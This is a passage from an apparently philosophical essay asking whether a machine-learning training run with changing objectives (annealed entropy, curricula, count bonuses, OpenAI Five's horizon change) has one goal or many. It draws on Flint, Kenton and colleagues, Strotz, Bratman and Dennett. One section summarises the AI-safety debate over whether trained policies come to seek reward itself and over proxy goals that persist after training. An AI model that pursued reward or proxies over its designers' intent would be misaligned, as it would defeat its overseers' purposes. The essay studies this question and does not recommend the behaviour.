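Flint notes that every physical system eventually decays, and suggests that the definition could include a time limit. For a scheduled run, the choice of limit can determine which target the system counts as pursuing. If a model trains to convergence on a target of 1 and then on a target of 3, the system moves reliably towards 1 if the limit is the end of the first stage, and towards 3 if it is the end of the second. The definition gives no reason to choose one limit over the other. The same is true of a curriculum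 whose stages conflict, but a curriculum whose examples all agree may have the same target throughout.

A curriculum that selects tasks by learning progress is harder to classify. A small disturbance could change which tasks it selects, and so which skills the network ends up with. If such differences grow during training, the run is more like the billiard balls. Testing this would require disturbing real runs.

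Curiosity rewards can produce a target, such as equal visits to two rooms, that is not a place or a final state. Suppose a learner knows its visit counts, earns only a count bonus and can enter either of two rooms. It tends to keep the two counts equal. If both counts are 10 and someone changes one to 4, the learner returns to that room until the counts match again. The tendency towards equal counts persists as the bonus for each room fades.

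None of these runs would repair its own schedule. If someone deleted the second half of the annealing schedule, the temperature would stay at 0.5 and training would continue. Engineers watching the run would notice and restore the missing part, as the builders in one of Flint's examples replace walls that someone has removed overnight. The engineers and the computer together can therefore recover from more kinds of disturbance than the computer alone, and they return to the designers' aim.

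Flint warns against asking which part of an optimising system does the optimising, and compares this to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Drawing the system's boundary in different places can still give different targets. If the system is only the computer, the target depends on whatever schedule it is given, but if the system includes the engineers, the schedule is one of the things it can correct.

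### Ends for the process, means for the designers

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its simplest example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. The mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so a mouse that chooses right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three quarters of the time, choosing right would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that had learned about the change would choose left.

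By this definition, a reinforcement learning process is an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. A finished policy generally isn't one, because its parameters no longer change. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats similarly. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

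They also distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values only as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so it valued its position only as a means. It would still respond to changes in a variable it valued for its own sake, even if that variable had no further effects.

We can apply the same test to an entropy bonus. If variety early in training had no effect on the final policy, the designers would have no reason to keep the bonus, since they wanted variety only as a means. But as long as the temperature was positive, each gradient step would still favour variety. While the bonus lasts, variety is therefore an end for the training process, in Kenton and colleagues' sense, and a means for the designers.

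Curricula and curiosity rewards give the same result. Training on easy problems lowers the loss on those problems even if it doesn't help with the hard ones. A count bonus rewards a learner for entering new rooms even if none of them can ever contain a task reward. In both cases, designers who cared only about the final task would remove that part of the objective.

If the designers swap the rewards of the first two actions, training adapts and produces a different policy. But if they change only the second half of the schedule, the first half of training stays the same, as in the two-step example. Ordinary training is therefore an agent with respect to the current loss, but not the result of the whole run. A search over schedules can be an agent with respect to that result if it would choose a different first half when the second half changed.

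Kenton and colleagues stress that the answer also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out what an agent ultimately values, the means to it will look like ends. Their example of how detail matters is actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates how good each action is and an actor chooses the action with the best estimate. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, a critic that aims for accurate estimates and an actor that aims for highly rated actions. A coarser model contains a single agent that aims for reward. Similarly, a schedule can have many objectives in a model with a variable for each training step, but only one in a model that includes just the choice of schedule and the final score.

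Fast schedules are also a difficulty because Kenton and colleagues assume that learning has converged when they determine an agent's policy under given conditions. If the temperature changes before learning converges, there may be no settled policy to examine.

Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention, developed in the 1980s, describes the designers better. Bratman argues that people commit to partial plans and fill in the details later. They need to find means to the ends they have adopted, keep their plans consistent, and avoid reconsidering them without a good reason. An early step belongs to the same plan as a later one if the person takes both to reach the same end.

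The designers of an annealed run can have a single aim even though the loss changes at every step, because they intend the early bonus to help the program find a better policy. The same is true of a teacher who starts with easy tasks, or engineers who add a curiosity bonus to help a robot find a distant goal. Even the engineers of the original OpenAI Five run had a plan in this sense, though a very partial one.

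A computer running a schedule also carries out steps that somebody fixed in advance, but it didn't adopt the first step for the sake of the last, and it won't look for another if the first doesn't help. Bratman meant his theory for agents that can do both, so it offers little guidance about a system that can't. It also leaves open what to conclude about a team whose members agreed on a schedule for different reasons.

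### When preferences change over time

People also change what they want, and a sequence of objectives can be thought of as a series of selves with different preferences. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when such selves would disagree. In his model, a person plans how to consume a fixed stock of something over time, giving less weight to satisfaction that is further away. The person later reviews the plan, when the same dates are closer.

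Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to this year, 0.5 to next year and 0.4 to the year after, and satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption. The best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, so from a stock of 1.9 the person plans to consume 1, 0.5 and 0.4. A year later, 0.9 is left, but the two remaining years now have weights of 1 and 0.5, so the best plan is to consume 0.6 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 and 0.4. The person abandons the original plan although nothing unexpected has happened. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the new plan would have matched the old one. Strotz proved that the plans match only if the weights fall at a constant rate, and called this the harmony case.

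Preferences can change over time without conflicting. Strotz distinguishes preferences that depend on how far away something is from those that depend on its calendar date. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. The importance of that date doesn't change as it approaches, so it gives them no reason to revise their plans. An annealed temperature is more like the birthday than like impatience, which depends on how far away something is. A person could value variety in January and results in December, know this all along, and never regret a plan.

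Successive selves conflict only if the earlier ones also care about what happens later. In the earlier example, a model trains on a target of 1 and then on a target of 3. If the first loss means that x should be 1 during the first stage, the second stage doesn't conflict with it, but if it means that x should be 1 from then on, the second stage does. The gradient steps are the same under both readings, so we can't use them to decide which is right. The same difficulty arises with a curriculum, because the loss on easy problems includes no preference about what comes next in training.

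A count bonus does not fit Strotz's basic formula. The formula adds up the satisfaction from each date separately, but each visit to a room reduces the reward for the next visit. A learner that has access to its visit counts and uses a constant discount rate could still plan ahead and keep to the plan. Without the counts, it would not predict that the reward will decline.

Strotz's analysis applies more directly to policies. Reinforcement learning usually discounts at a constant rate, which is the harmony case, so a policy has no built-in reason to abandon a plan mid-episode. But during the second OpenAI Five training run, engineers lowered the discount rate by raising the reward horizon from 180 to 360 seconds. If a reward's weight falls by a factor of e over each horizon, a reward of 1.5 that arrives after 120 seconds is worth 0.77 with the first horizon and 1.07 with the second. A policy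 optimal for the first horizon would therefore choose an immediate reward of 1 over the later 1.5, while one optimal for the second would wait.

Designers can face Strotz's problem too. He says that people who expect to change their minds can either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. OpenAI's engineers did something a little like binding themselves when they planned the schedule for their second run beforehand, although they could still depart from it.

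### Three tests on one annealed run

We can now interrupt, extend and disturb the annealed run. Halfway through, the temperature is 0.5 and the policy takes the three actions with probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. If training stops there, whether it has failed depends on the standard:

| Standard | Score of the halfway policy | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.889 | 1 |
| Reward plus entropy at a temperature of 0.5 | 1.335 | 1.335 |
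| Reward plus entropy at a temperature of 1 | 1.781 | 1.821 |

The run succeeded completely by the loss in use when it stopped. It fell short only by the standard the designers cared about, reward alone, which the remaining steps would have brought it closer to meeting. The computer has no record of a failure unless someone programmed it to compare the result with that standard. The policy takes the second-best action 42 per cent of the time, and nothing in it shows that training ended early.

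An unfinished schedule is not always a failure, even to its designers. OpenAI's engineers could stop their second run early because they judged it by its level of play, not by whether it finished the schedule.

If training instead continues after the temperature reaches zero, the policy moves ever closer to always taking the first action. The designers are happy to let it run, so this test does not separate the last objective from the overall aim. The test would separate them for the earlier language model whose last stage rewards short replies, because the developers would stop training before the replies became too short to be useful. Similarly, a curriculum that ends with only hard problems may lead the model to forget the easy ones if training continues. With a count bonus, the schedule never ends.

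For the third test, suppose someone changes the policy's probabilities to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. If this happens halfway through, at a temperature of 0.5, the next policy gradient step raises the logit of the best action and lowers that of the second-best, so the policy begins to recover at once. If it happens when the temperature is already zero, the run can recover only through the slow escape from a second-best action described earlier, which may take far more steps than anyone is willing to run.

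So the run has a target it returns to, but it becomes less able to return within a given time as the temperature falls. The finished policy cannot return by itself. If someone alters its parameters after training, it behaves differently from then on, unless the designers notice and restore a saved copy.

Disturbing the weights can also show that part of the result was never a target. In the two-parameter example, an earlier objective affected the difference between x and y. If someone removed that effect, nothing in the process would restore it.

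### Is a reward something to aim at?

These tests assume that a run aims at an objective. Some AI safety researchers think this is a misunderstanding of what rewards do. In a policy-gradient method, the reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the actions that came before the reward. This changes the network, but the network does not have to represent the reward or try to get more of it.

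Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts litter in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to recognise litter, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no reason to press it. The robot has come to pursue collecting litter, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons, so it would then collect less litter.

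Sceptics argue that although training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanied the reward. If the goal in a maze was the only red object, training selected for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals that care mainly about doing so.

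On this view, a schedule is a series of influences on a network, and it is a mistake to look for the one true reward among them. Reward shaping fits the view well, since designers add shaping rewards to guide learning rather than to describe what they value. Brown and Young's maze agents fit it too, because they kept pursuing colours and shapes that had only accompanied an earlier reward.

Critics object that a policy that understands its situation and chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will outperform one that only tries to do the task, whenever the two aims call for different actions. If that happens often enough in training, gradient descent should favour the reward seeker. Critics also say that the comparison with people and evolution may be weak evidence, because much besides learning from rewards shapes what people want. They add that the argument was made for methods that directly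 reinforce a policy's actions, so it may not apply to systems that plan ahead using a model of reward. At least one proponent of the argument has since accepted that a language model may already have thoughts about reward from pretraining, which later training could reinforce.

Another objection is that the argument does not distinguish the training algorithm's target from the policy's. The algorithm may optimise reward, in that its steps tend to increase it, even if the policy it produces aims at something else. The sceptics give good reasons not to infer the policy's goals from any reward in the schedule, but they do not rule out that the training process moves towards a target in Flint's sense. They also agree that designers have purposes.

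In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question a different assumption, that learning means finding a solution to a task and then stopping. They want researchers to also study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and may never reach an optimal policy. They acknowledge that this leaves open what the goal of learning is if there is no solution to find.

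Annealing is a clear example of the approach they criticise. Designers lower the temperature because they expect the learner to need less variety as it approaches a solution, but this leaves the learner least able to adapt at the end of the run. If the rewards of the first two actions swapped after the temperature had reached zero, the learner would be in much the same position as after the late disturbance, with nearly all its probability on what had become the second-best action. A learner that had to handle such changes would do better to keep some entropy permanently.

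Their criticism has less force if the task is fixed and the designers want a finished product. A program that solves one maze does not need to adapt to another. But the criticism applies well to adaptive curricula, because the mixture of tasks may keep changing for as long as training continues. It also applies to a curiosity reward in a world where the learner never runs out of new places.

Abel and colleagues also doubt that every goal amounts to maximising a reward. They cite a proof that a reward function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. One is that the person can compare any two outcomes. Designers who could not say how much speed they would give up for safety would violate this condition. They could still have purposes, but no single reward function would capture those purposes, and their schedule might express a compromise they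 had never written down.

### The case for each answer

For the annealed run, expected reward is a good candidate for a single final objective, because it is what the designers want, it is the last objective, and the run returns to it after most disturbances. It is also harder to replace than the entropy bonus without changing where the run ends. If the designers replace the bonus with a slowly vanishing KL penalty, using a reference policy that gives every action some probability, the middle of the run changes but it still ends with the first action. If they instead raise the third action's reward to 2, the run ends with the third action. One can usually replace a means and still reach the same end, so it is natural to call the bonus a means and the reward an end.

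The argument works only if there is a single best action. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the choice between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty changes which optimal policy the run reaches. A defender can answer that the objective was only to reach some optimal policy, so the run succeeds either way. That answer fails for OpenAI's second run, where the last objective still differed from what the designers ultimately wanted. One can still say that the run had a single objective, but only if the designers' intentions define it. Two runs with identical steps could then have different objectives if their designers wanted different things.

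The view that a run has a sequence of objectives avoids this problem because it refers only to the losses used in training. It lets us predict how the run will respond to a disturbance at any moment, and it counts entropy as an objective, not just a means, while the gradient steps are increasing it directly. It also makes the traces of earlier training easy to understand. The maze agents that still favoured blue objects had earlier been rewarded for reaching a blue diamond, and for three million steps that was as much an objective as the one that replaced it.

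This works well for a few long stages but less well for a smooth schedule. If the temperature changes at each of a million steps, the run has a million objectives, each of which lasts for one step and is never reached. It is a stretch to call each of these a goal. The number of objectives can also depend on how the run is described. When a feedback rule adjusts the temperature to keep entropy at a floor, the loss changes constantly, but the constrained problem may stay the same. Müller and Cayci's result is an even harder case, because the same path of policies can come from a fixed reward or from a KL penalty whose weight keeps falling. Counting objectives by the losses in the code would then give different answers for two runs that produce the same policies throughout.

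One view is that the run has no objective of its own, so there are none to count. The current loss, the update rule, the schedule and chance determine each step. The process does not foresee later stages, choose means to an end or notice when it falls short. Everything that seems to require a goal for the whole run, such as the judgement that a policy halfway through training is unfinished, comes from the designers. We can predict the next step just as well without attributing a goal to the process.

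Dennett's Martian example is also a reply to this argument. The Martians can predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers without mentioning goals, but it doesn't follow that the stockbroker has none. They miss a pattern that stays the same when the details change. Training has such a pattern, because different seeds, starting points and moderate disturbances lead to similar results, which is not true of billiard balls. The reply succeeds if this kind of stability is enough for a goal, but not if a goal also requires foresight, because changing the later part of an ordinary schedule doesn't affect the earlier steps.
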